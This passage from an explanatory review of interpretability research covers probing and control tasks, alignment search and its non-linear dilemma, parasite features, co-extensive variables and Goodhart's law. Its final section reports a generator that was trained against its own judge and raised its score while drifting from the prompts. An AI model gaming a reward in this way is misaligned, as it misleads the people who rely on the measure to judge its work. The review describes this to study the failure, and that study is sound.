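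Their own method, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. Where several concepts could explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the strongest. It attributed less than 1% of the variation to the lens in the clean model at every level of correlation. Across the ten models, its figure for the lens at the output rose from about 0 to 43%. ICON also showed that early layers of both a clean and an affected model encoded the lens, because it was visible in the images, but only the affected model kept it through to the output.

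To check ICON against known answers, Rane and colleagues generated artificial images from a causal model with 100 concepts, only 15 of which influenced what the network encoded. They determined each concept's true importance by intervening on the causal model and measuring how much the network's activations varied. On a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (complete disagreement), ICON's errors in two internal layers were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. At the final output, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance of the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12 when estimated with probes, but barely changed when estimated with ICON.

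ICON doesn't edit activations, so its evidence of use is indirect. A concept can account for a large share of a late layer's variation and still have little effect on the decision, as g₃ does in the small network. The method also needs labels for every concept it compares, although it reports how much variation those concepts leave unexplained. If a shortcut and a legitimate sign of disease occurred in exactly the same test images, ICON could not separate their contributions.

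## How flexible may the mapping from network to concept be?

Probes and alignment maps both translate activations into the values of a concept. If researchers allow a very complicated translation, the translation itself can perform the computation that they credit to the network.

Suppose an activation simply stores two input bits, h = (x₁, x₂), and the concept is "the two bits are equal". A linear probe can classify at most three of the four possible inputs correctly. A non-linear probe with two hidden units can compute

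1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

which is 1 if the bits are equal and 0 otherwise. The hand-built network in the previous section compared its first pair with the same two units. Here they belong to the probe, so its perfect score shows only that the activation contains both bits.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an activation preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. For example, a probe as powerful as a language model could judge whether statements are true from activations that encoded only their words.

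### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much a probe could learn by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, using 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For comparison, they created a *control task* by assigning every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Dog" might always count as a verb and "ran" as an adjective, whatever the sentence. No rule of English predicts these tags, so a probe has to memorise them. They defined

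selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large non-linear one is much better at memorising. Its lead of 0.1 points over the linear probe may therefore come from its own capacity. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

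Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which helps a probe memorise their tags.

Low selectivity shows only that a probe *could* have memorised its answers. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, also object that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case in which selectivity seems to fail as a measure. A method that obtains labels through prompts scored 74.48% on the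 control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective method tested, although a different test had pointed to the opposite conclusion.

Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching them into another run will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by recognising their position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes' AUROC averaged 0.284 higher for a Llama model and 0.263 higher for a Qwen model, so position alone can't explain their success.

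### Should probes be simple?

From the viewpoint of information theory, preferring simple probes looks like a mistake. A probe's loss gives only a lower bound on how much information the activations contain about a concept, so a simple probe with a high loss underestimates that information. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the best-performing probe, however complex it is.

This is correct as advice on estimating information, but the amount of information says little about what a network has computed. If Z is the concept, x the input and h the activation, then

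I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; x),

because processing an input can't add information about it. If no two inputs have the same activation, the two sides are equal. By this measure, every layer of such a network contains everything that the text reveals about every concept, even if the network's weights are random. Researchers usually want to know something else, namely whether the network has made the concept easier to read.

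Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a measure that takes this into account. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender knows the labels. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.014 bits for p = 0.99. The receiver also needs the probe, so the total is

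description length = bits for the probe + bits for the labels, given the probe.

Sending 1,000 evenly balanced yes-or-no labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. A probe that takes 50 bits to describe and gives every correct label a probability of 0.99 reduces the total to about 65 bits. An equally accurate probe that takes 900 bits to describe reduces it only to about 915. In another version, the sender transmits the labels in batches, and the sender and receiver both train the same probe on the batches sent so far. Labels then take more bits to send if the probe needs many examples to learn the concept.

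Judging probes by description length weighs their simplicity against their accuracy, rather than strictly preferring simple probes. The description length still depends on how one encodes the probe and which concept one trains it to predict.

### Black and white, mine and yours

Experiments with the board game Othello show that the choice of concept can determine whether linear probes work. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to predict legal next moves from lists of moves alone, then tested whether its activations encoded the state of the board. Linear probes failed to tell whether a square was empty, black or white, but non-linear probes succeeded. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention this as apparent evidence of a non-linear representation, along with later work by Nanda and colleagues that cast doubt on that interpretation. The later work found that linear probes succeed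 if the labels are "empty", "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move.

For an occupied square, let c be 1 if the piece is black and −1 if it is white. Let m be 1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Finally, let q be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Then c = q·m:

| About to move | Piece | Black or white (c) | Mine or yours (m) |
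|---|---|---|---|
| Black (q = 1) | Black | 1 | 1 |
| Black (q = 1) | White | −1 | −1 |
| White (q = −1) | Black | 1 | −1 |
| White (q = −1) | White | −1 | 1 |

The labels agree when Black is about to move and are opposite when White is. Players normally alternate, so the labels agree on every second move.

Suppose the network stores m and q along separate directions. A linear probe for "black" would compute a score of the form am + bq + d. The score must be positive for black pieces, where m and q are both 1 or both −1. Adding the scores for these two cases gives 2d, so d must be positive. The score must be negative for white pieces, where m and q differ. Adding the scores for the two white cases also gives 2d, so d must be negative. No linear probe can meet both requirements, but a non-linear probe can compute |m + q| − 1, which is 1 for black pieces and −1 for white ones.

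The non-linear probe therefore converts the network's variable into the researcher's. The network itself represents the board, since Li and colleagues could change its predicted moves by editing the board state that their probes read. A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a network lacks a concept, because a closely related concept may be linearly readable. If the researchers had used only positions with Black to move, "black" and "mine" would have picked out the same pieces. A linear probe would have seemed to detect black pieces, but on White's turns it would have scored white pieces above black ones.

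### Any algorithm in any network

One might expect interventions to settle such questions, because they test what the network does with an activation. But a swap also depends on a mapping. *Distributed alignment search*, a common method for finding one, works as follows:

1. Apply a map φ to the activations of the base and source inputs, which gives each activation a new set of coordinates.
2. In the base's coordinates, replace those assigned to the algorithm's variable with the source's.
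3. Apply the inverse map φ⁻¹ and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust φ until the network's answers after such swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

Researchers usually restrict φ to rotations, which let a variable lie along any directions in activation space, not just along individual neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in a network trained on the same-or-different task, no sets of neurons matched the circuit's variables directly, but a rotation revealed them.

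Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any one-to-one map. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- One could number all possible inputs, as one can with texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that clearly produces it.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, for all the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
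- The network solves the task correctly for every input.

If these assumptions hold, *every* algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of the network, as long as interventions use only values that inputs can produce. The assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights meets the second one with probability 1, if one ignores rounding.

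The proof constructs a map that does nearly all the computation itself. The circuit from the previous section checks whether each of two pairs is equal and then compares the results. We can number all its inputs and let φ turn the activation for input 17 into (17, 17) and the one for input 42 into (42, 42). We assign the first coordinate to B₁, the variable for "the first pair is equal", and leave the second free. In this example, both pairs are unequal in input 42, and only the first pair is equal in input 17. Swapping B₁ from input 42 into input 17 gives (42, 17), which no input produces.

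According to the circuit, the first pair now counts as unequal and the second pair is unequal too, so the answer should be "yes". The researcher can therefore define φ⁻¹(42, 17) as some activation for which the network answers "yes". There are always enough unused activations to do this for every combination, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1. The map contains a complete table of the algorithm's answers, so the network only has to have a different activation for every input and some way to trigger each answer.

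### What flexible maps found in practice

The theorem doesn't establish that training can find such a map. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of varying complexity and measured IIA on swaps they had not used in training. Their non-linear maps were reversible neural networks.

The first experiments used small networks with three hidden layers of 16 units for the same-or-different task. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares both pairs fitted the early layers well and the third layer much less well. With non-linear maps, it fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so the difference under linear maps may not show where the network stores its intermediate results. The most complex maps even reached an IIA above 80% on networks with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because they don't solve the task.

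For one algorithm, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map, about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no task. This algorithm copies the first of the four inputs into a variable and computes the answer from this copy and the other inputs. The activations probably still contained enough information to identify the inputs, since no two of 1,280,000 sampled inputs had the same activation. But activations lay closer together if the inputs agreed on which pairs were equal, which makes it harder to tell individual inputs apart. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on only 1,000 examples, it fitted them with an IIA above 99%, but with 1,280,000 examples it did not get above 55% even on the training data. The maps apparently lacked the capacity to memorise what the proof requires.

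The other main experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A typical input was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm uses a single variable to record whether the giver was introduced first or second, then picks the other name.

Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm almost perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, and less accurately with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a sufficiently complex map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly at every stage. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

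This pattern makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. They also note that the linear maps' IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so these maps may have learned part of the task too. They call the remaining problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Allowing only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but allowing any map makes the test trivial, and there is no principled way to decide how complex the maps may be.

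### Parasite features

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a normal English language model with one added neuron, which is −1 if a sentence's subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. No later part of the model uses this neuron. A separate direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

Some made-up numbers show what a linear map can do with these two directions. Let an activation be h = (gender, number), and suppose the model writes "are" if the second entry is above 0 and "is" otherwise. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −0.5), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −0.5). Now swap the part along w = (1, 1)/√2, which lies halfway between the two directions:

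| Direction swapped | Man's activation after the swap | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −0.5) | is |
| Gender only | (1, −0.5) | is |
| Number only | (−1, −0.5) | is |
| Halfway between | (0, 0.5) | are |

The swap reads gender from one direction and writes the difference into another, so gender seems to control the verb even though the model never uses the gender neuron. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. They report that distributed alignment search finds such features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, when it uses linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

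In this example, the mistake is visible in the model's ordinary behaviour, because the unedited model also writes "is" after "the woman". It would be harder to notice in a dataset where every male subject is singular and every female subject is plural, since gender and number would then predict the same verbs. Testing the two directions separately, as in the table, would still help. But researchers rarely know that a particular neuron in a real network is inactive, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that defining when two directions in a network operate independently is difficult.

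### Several explanations for one network

The theorem also implies that one network can fit many algorithms. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of these computed "exactly one of A and B is 1", using two hidden layers of three units. They tested two algorithms for it:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
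- (B and not A) or (A and not B)

These give the same answers but use different intermediate steps:

| A, B | A or B | Not both | B only | A only | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both algorithms had mappings with an IIA of 1, 159 in total. These mappings assigned variables to sets of neurons, so the result doesn't depend on complex non-linear mappings. Méloux and colleagues also started from the network and looked for parts that could do the task alone. They found 85, each of which could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

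In further networks, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 with two units per hidden layer to 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. The number fell when networks had to learn up to four tasks at once, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. This may limit the problem in large models, which learn many tasks, but nobody can enumerate their explanations to check. A task with four basic inputs is also an extreme case, because only 16 different yes-or-no variables can be defined over them.

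Even a single algorithm can fit a network in several ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment maps between a given pair of models are not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that exact agreement between two models under corresponding interventions need not show where the network represents each variable.

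Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that uniqueness is unnecessary. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, which make the same predictions in different terms. If someone only wants to control a network's output, two mappings that both work may be equally good. But an IIA of 1 is not enough evidence that a network checks "A or B" *rather than* "A only".

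### Testing maps on new inputs

The map in Sutter, Minder and colleagues' proof is an extreme form of overfitting, since it requires complete knowledge of the network and of every input. A map that researchers learn from limited data and that works on different data is much harder to explain away. Their Pythia maps did work on new sentences, but these contained names that had also appeared in training. In a further experiment on the 410-million-parameter model, they trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another:

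| Model | Map | Overlapping names | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Non-linear | Near-perfect | No alignment |
| Fully trained | Non-linear | Near-perfect | Perfect |
| Fully trained | Linear | Near-perfect | Reasonably high |

The non-linear map had fitted both the trained model and the random one, but the new names separated them. This is the strongest experimental reply to the objection, and it doesn't require researchers to give up non-linear maps, but it comes from one model and one task. A failure to find a map can also be a failure to train it. In one of five other training runs of this model, the non-linear search found no alignment even though the model had learned the task.

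Geiger, Harding and Icard reach a similar conclusion from the philosophy of explanation. They consider a second circuit for the same-or-different task. It computes D₁, which is 1 if the first pair is equal, and separately computes the final answer, D₂, from all four inputs at once. No part of it records whether the second pair is equal. But this is the case exactly when D₁ = D₂, so a one-to-one translation can define

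B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂, otherwise 0.

After this translation, the second circuit implements the original one, but the corresponding interventions are strange. Setting B₁ to 0 requires both fixing D₁ and replacing the rule for D₂ with one that checks only whether the second pair is unequal.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the second circuit uses the original algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation correctly predicts the effect of every intervention it covers. Many people would deny that it really uses the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard also hold that such a claim can be true without being a good explanation. Besides explaining observed behaviours, people usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. An algorithm helps with this only if the system also processes new inputs through the same internal variables, which is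 unlikely if the translation has little to do with how the system works.

As evidence that some maps meet this standard, they cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps. Locating a task's causal variables in a model helped predict how the model would behave on changed versions of the task, where other prediction methods could fail. For example, in a task about whether a price lies between two numbers, the currency might change from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. A map that had only memorised the original examples would give no reason to expect these predictions to succeed.

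Linearity is a rule of thumb with some justification, since later layers can easily read linearly available information. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length, and a linear map can't separate the two. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear map, and they expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

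The objection therefore defeats any claim that rests only on a well-fitting map existing. It is much weaker against a map that researchers fix in advance and test on changed inputs, especially if the same procedure fails on a random network. Such a test can still miss a parasite feature. The gender neuron and the number direction would work just as well with "king" and "queen" as with "man" and "woman", so the swap would transfer perfectly to new nouns. To detect the parasite feature, researchers would have to include inputs where gender and grammatical number disagree.

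## Can one co-extensive variable replace another without loss?

If a readout F and a concept C agree on every input in a domain D, then F can replace C without loss for sorting and counting inputs from D. Other uses require more than agreement on D. F and C may disagree on inputs outside D, and changing F may not change C. An explanation that names F may misdescribe how a system works, and people who select or train on F may produce cases where F no longer matches C.

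### Sorting and counting inside the shared domain

Suppose that F(x) = C(x) for every x in D. Let Q be any quantity that someone computes from the inputs in D and a variable's values on them. Q depends on the variable only through those values, and F and C have the same values on D, so

Q(F) = Q(C).

For example, suppose C is "the writer liked the product", F is "four or five stars", and the two agree on every review in a shop's archive. Both then give the same number of favourable reviews, the same share in each month and the same correlation with price. If the shop sends a voucher to every dissatisfied customer, the same people receive one whichever variable it uses. The proof doesn't depend on how the variables are defined, so a difference in definition can't affect these results.

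The proof needs exact equality on all of D. If F and C are equal only with probability 1 over a source of inputs, all averages over that source are still the same, but a search of D may find exceptions. If they disagree on a fraction ε of cases, their shares of positive cases differ by at most ε. But in a subgroup that makes up a fraction s of all cases, the disagreement rate can be as high as ε/s (or 100%, if ε is larger than s), because all the disagreements may lie in that subgroup.

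### New inputs

Now suppose that some new inputs lie outside D. Let q be their share, and let d be the rate at which F and C disagree on them. Since there are no disagreements inside D,

P(F ≠ C) = (1 − q) · 0 + q · d = q · d.

If 5% of the new cases lie outside D and F and C disagree on 40% of those, using F instead of C gives the wrong value in 2% of the new cases.

A low average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a shop wants to find reviews that report a safety hazard, and in its archive these are exactly the reviews that contain the word "dangerous". The shop then starts selling phone chargers, and their buyers write things like "smoke came out of the plug". Its next 10,000 reviews look like this:

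| Reviews | Number | Report a hazard | Contain "dangerous" | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar products | 9,900 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Chargers | 100 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| All | 10,000 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Here q is 1% and d is 45%, so the error rate is only 0.45%. But searching for the word misses 45 of the 50 hazards, or 90%. A rule that flagged no reviews would have an error rate of 0.5%, which is almost as low.

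Agreement on the old data doesn't show how large d will be. Klein's most accurate probes for restaurant service in Qwen had ordinary AUROCs of about 0.96, but reached only 0.44–0.69 on reviews where the opinions of the service and the food conflicted. The most accurate occupation probes reached 0.83–0.97 on their own conflicting cases. With perfect aliasing, the change can be total. When Jayabahu reversed the rule in a comparison task, a probe's AUROC fell from 1.000 to exactly 0.

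A test that uses only conflicting cases can also mislead in the opposite direction. Klein points out that a score that measures only the nuisance would rank these cases perfectly if its sign were reversed. A new domain is therefore more informative if it includes cases where the two attributes agree as well as cases where they conflict.

### Setting one variable instead of the other

Co-extensive variables match when nobody interferes with them, but an intervention can change one without changing the other. Even if all creatures with hearts have kidneys, as in Quine's example, a surgeon can remove the kidneys and leave the heart in place.

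A causal model with two variables is enough to show this:

- C := U
- F := C

U stands for whatever determines C, and ":=" means that the left side gets its value from the right side. F equals C for every value of U. Setting F to 1 replaces the second equation with F := 1 but leaves the first as it was, so C doesn't change. We can add an effect of C, Y := C, and compare the interventions when U is 0:

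| | C | F | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set C to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set F to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Let C be whether a customer liked a product, F whether they gave it at least four stars, and Y whether they buy from the shop again. An employee who changes a rating from one star to five in the database doesn't make the customer like the product or buy again.

If the third equation were Y := F instead, setting F would have the same effect on Y as setting C. This could be true if Y were whether the shop's website recommends the product. Without interventions, both versions produce the same data, so even agreement over all possible inputs doesn't show which one is right.

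Before testing such a claim, one has to say what counts as setting the variable. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) defines a causal model as valid relative to a specification of which real actions correspond to which interventions in the model. The model is valid if each action has the predicted result. "Making the customer like the product" could mean repairing the product or replacing it, and these might affect later purchases differently. Similarly, one could "set sentiment to positive" in a language model by rewriting the prompt or by adding a direction to an activation.

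Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that features which detect a word are seldom good at producing it. They took random samples of features from sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and listed the 20 tokens that each feature's direction most directly promotes. A feature's *input score* is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. Its *output score* measures how much strengthening the feature raises the probability of a listed token. Two of their examples show the contrast:

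| Feature | Input score | Output score | Effect of strengthening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "primary", layer 8 | 0.82 | 0.000005 | Repeats "school", as if the previous word had been "primary" |
| "hair", layer 22 | 0 | 0.81 | Fluent text about hair |

Features in early layers tended to have high input scores and those in late layers high output scores, and few features had both. Choosing features by output score also improved steering on the AxBench benchmark. In Gemma-2-9B, the average score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. An earlier study had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for steering with autoencoder features. Selection explains only part of the difference, because Arad and colleagues scored higher than the earlier study even before selecting features.

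Swapping in activations from another run doesn't isolate one component's contribution either. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual estimate of a component's effect also includes its interactions with other components. For example, if the output is A · B, changing A from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when B is 1 but has no effect when B is 0, so the measured effect of A depends partly on B.

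### Three levels of causal claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about networks with a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three levels: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support claims at a higher one. Their main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

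| Level | Evidence | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations predict which prompts the model refuses | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing activations changes how often the model refuses | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new attacks |
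| Counterfactual | For one harmful request that the model answered, a changed activation would have led to refusal | The change would have caused refusal in this run | The same holds for other prompts |

An edit's average effect doesn't show how it changed the response to each prompt. Suppose an edit raises the refusal rate from 50% to 60%. It may have changed the response from compliance to refusal on 10% of all prompts, or it may have changed compliance to refusal on 50% and refusal to compliance on 40%.

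Researchers can check an edit's effect on a prompt by running the prompt with and without the edit. It is harder to know whether the edit corresponds to the counterfactual they care about, such as "if the model had recognised this request as harmful". That depends on what else the edit changes and what it holds fixed. Joshi and colleagues consider it an open question when activation patching gives the same answer as a proper counterfactual.

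They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. About half used wording that readers could take as a stronger claim than the method supported, such as "encodes" for a probing result. They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. The figure depends on how they assigned verbs to levels, since some researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe works. Barez and colleagues are stricter and don't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability.

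Different uses also tolerate different kinds of ambiguity. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classification needs a concept only up to a linear mixture with others, while editing a particular piece of knowledge needs its individual components. For instance, suppose a network stores sentiment s and topic t as

a = s + t and b = s − t.

A linear probe can recover sentiment perfectly as (a + b)/2, so using a and b loses nothing when classifying texts by sentiment. But raising a by 2 with b fixed raises both sentiment and topic by 1, so changing sentiment alone requires adjusting a and b together.

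### Explanation and the equal-inputs puzzle

An explanation also implies what would have happened under other conditions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe an example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If all the targets so far have been crimson, "red" and "crimson" are co-extensive on them. But "it pecked because the target was crimson" wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet target.

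A blog post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, argues that causal abstraction can approve a similarly misleading explanation. It considers a low-level model with inputs X₁ and X₂ and output X₅. The following equations are a reconstruction from the values worked through in the post:

- X₃ := X₁
- X₄ := X₂
- X₅ := X₃

The equation for X₄ is a guess, but nothing in the argument depends on it. The output comes from X₁, and X₂ is irrelevant to it. The proposed explanation is a simpler model in which Y₁ determines Y₂, which determines Y₃:

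- Y₂ := Y₁
- Y₃ := Y₂

The alignment map sets Y₁ = X₂, Y₂ = X₃ and Y₃ = X₅. The explanation therefore names the wrong input. But suppose that the two inputs are always equal, and that the only intervention is to set X₃, which corresponds to setting Y₂. The first four rows of this table cover every case in which something can change:

| X₁, X₂ | Intervention | Low-level model (X₂, X₃, X₅) | Explanation (Y₁, Y₂, Y₃) |
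|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | None | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 0 | Set X₃ and Y₂ to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | Set X₃ and Y₂ to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | None | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The models match in all four, so the explanation passes the test. It fails only in the last row, where the inputs differ. The post's author says the definition by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues has the same problem, since it too requires the models to match only under the interventions the alignment covers.

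One commenter replied that every causal model depends on assumptions about its inputs. For any explanation that works on a given set of inputs, one can construct another network that behaves identically on that set and differently elsewhere. The author agreed and found this unsurprising, but said the puzzle was that the explanation misrepresents the mechanism even on the inputs where its predictions are correct.

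Another commenter argued that explanations that hold only on a narrow range of inputs are still worth having, because networks often learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on adversarial ones. In this view, the explanation should explicitly state the condition "x₁ = x₂". The author answered that the condition would make the predictions correct but wouldn't make the model a good explanation of the mechanism.

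This is correct. With the condition added, an explanation that names X₁ and one that names X₂ make the same predictions, but only one describes how the system is connected. An engineer who wanted to disable the output by cutting an input would need to know which one to cut.

However, the puzzle doesn't rule out using interventions to reveal the mechanism. The tests never checked the link from Y₁ to Y₂, because they never changed X₂ separately from X₁. Setting X₂ to 1 while X₁ stays at 0 leaves X₃ at 0, whereas the explanation predicts 1. In a real network, researchers may be able to do this by changing an internal activation that carries only X₂, even if the two inputs are always equal in their data. This would test a combination of values that never occurs naturally, which is unavoidable when the natural data can't separate the two explanations. The author believes the puzzle has no easy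 solution and points to a fundamental limitation, but acknowledges not arguing for this in the post.

Stating the conditions under which an explanation holds can still make it more accurate. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, they could locate each number separately. By layer 11, they could locate only the full sum. In the layers between, no causal model with a partial sum, such as X + Y, fitted all inputs well.

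They therefore combined several causal models and assigned each input to one of them, or to none if no model with internal steps fitted. This creates a trade-off between how accurate an explanation is under interventions and how many inputs it covers. Combined models covered more inputs at every level of accuracy on this task and on a logic task. Such an explanation comes with a specified set of inputs to which it applies, but the puzzle shows that it may still be wrong about the cause for those inputs.

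### Selecting and training on a readout

Exceptions that are too rare to matter in a random sample can become common when people select cases with a high F, especially if the exceptions have unusually high readouts.

Suppose a language model writes replies whose quality C is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. For 99.9% of them, the readout F equals C. The other 0.1% contain some odd phrase that gives them a readout of 12, although their quality is 0. Someone generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest readout:

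| Replies generated (n) | Chance of keeping an exception | Average readout | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 12.0 | 0.0 |

The chance in the second column is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, because an exception is selected whenever the n replies include at least one. Moderate selection almost doubles the quality, but strong selection destroys it while the readout keeps rising. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training on the readout has a similar effect, because it makes replies with high readouts more likely.

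How bad the outcome is depends on the errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

M = G + ξ,

where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. They distinguish cases in which pushing M too far is merely useless from cases in which it harms the goal, and prove that the outcome depends on how likely extreme discrepancies are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to discrepancies that depend on the goal.

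If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, and G has four times the variance of ξ, then G averages about 0.8m among cases where M exceeds a high threshold m. Raising the threshold therefore keeps increasing the average of the goal G, even though M becomes nearly useless for ranking the remaining cases.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example where selection is harmful. One version of it has a goal that follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and a discrepancy with

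P(ξ > x | G) = e^(−G(x² − 1)) for x ≥ 1.

Large discrepancies are more likely when G is small. A very high M nearly always comes from a large ξ, so selecting for high M also selects for small G. Among cases with M above 20, G averages only about 0.0025. We can't tell which of these situations applies without knowing how F behaves in extreme cases, which ordinary test data rarely contain.

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, observed such a failure in Scale-RAE, a model that can both generate and interpret images. They rewarded it for producing images that its own interpreting part judged to match the prompt. In one version, this judge was a frozen copy. In the other, it shared weights with the generator, so that training the generator could also change the judge. They compared the rewards with a panel of three separately trained scoring models and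 with two benchmarks:

| | Frozen judge | Shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change on the GenEval benchmark | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Change on the DPG-Bench benchmark | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |
| Judge's AUROC on a fixed set of good and bad images | 0.812 throughout | From 0.812 to 0.630 |

The model's own score for its images rose in both versions. Sharing weights damaged the judge, but freezing the judge didn't prevent the failure. The frozen judge ranked the fixed images as well as before, but its rank correlation with the external panel on newly generated images fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator changed. The new images were coherent, and a measure of how typical they were for the original model put them within the range of 95% of its own images. But they departed from the prompt, for example by showing a van instead of a white truck. The judge therefore failed on ordinary-looking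 images that the original generator had rarely produced for those prompts.

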